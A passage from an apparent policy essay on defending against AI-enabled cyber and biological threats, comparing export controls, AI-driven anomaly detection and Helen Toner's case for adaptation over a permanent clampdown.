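Others would rely more on AI itself for defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy, and calls for models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to deviations. Simbian reported poor results for models looking for intruders, which is a reason not to count on this yet. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will come to resemble fraud prevention more than non-proliferation. Banks can tolerate some fraud as long as they keep losses down, and companies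 may be able to tolerate some cyberattacks in the same way. A society cannot treat a deliberate pandemic as a routine loss, so the case for also keeping restrictions is stronger in biology.

If defenders don't use the delay to fix flaws, the restriction only postpones the harm. In the hypothetical cyber case, attackers with an equally capable open-weight model would still succeed 90% of the time, however long the developer had withheld the original. If defenders had fixed enough flaws in the meantime, attackers would succeed only 30% of the time.

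Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Several new threats could arrive together, someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might not be able to change quickly enough. She thinks AI-aided attacks could then do enormous damage. She still prefers preparation to a permanent clampdown, which she thinks would restrict people's freedom and fail to keep the models from attackers.
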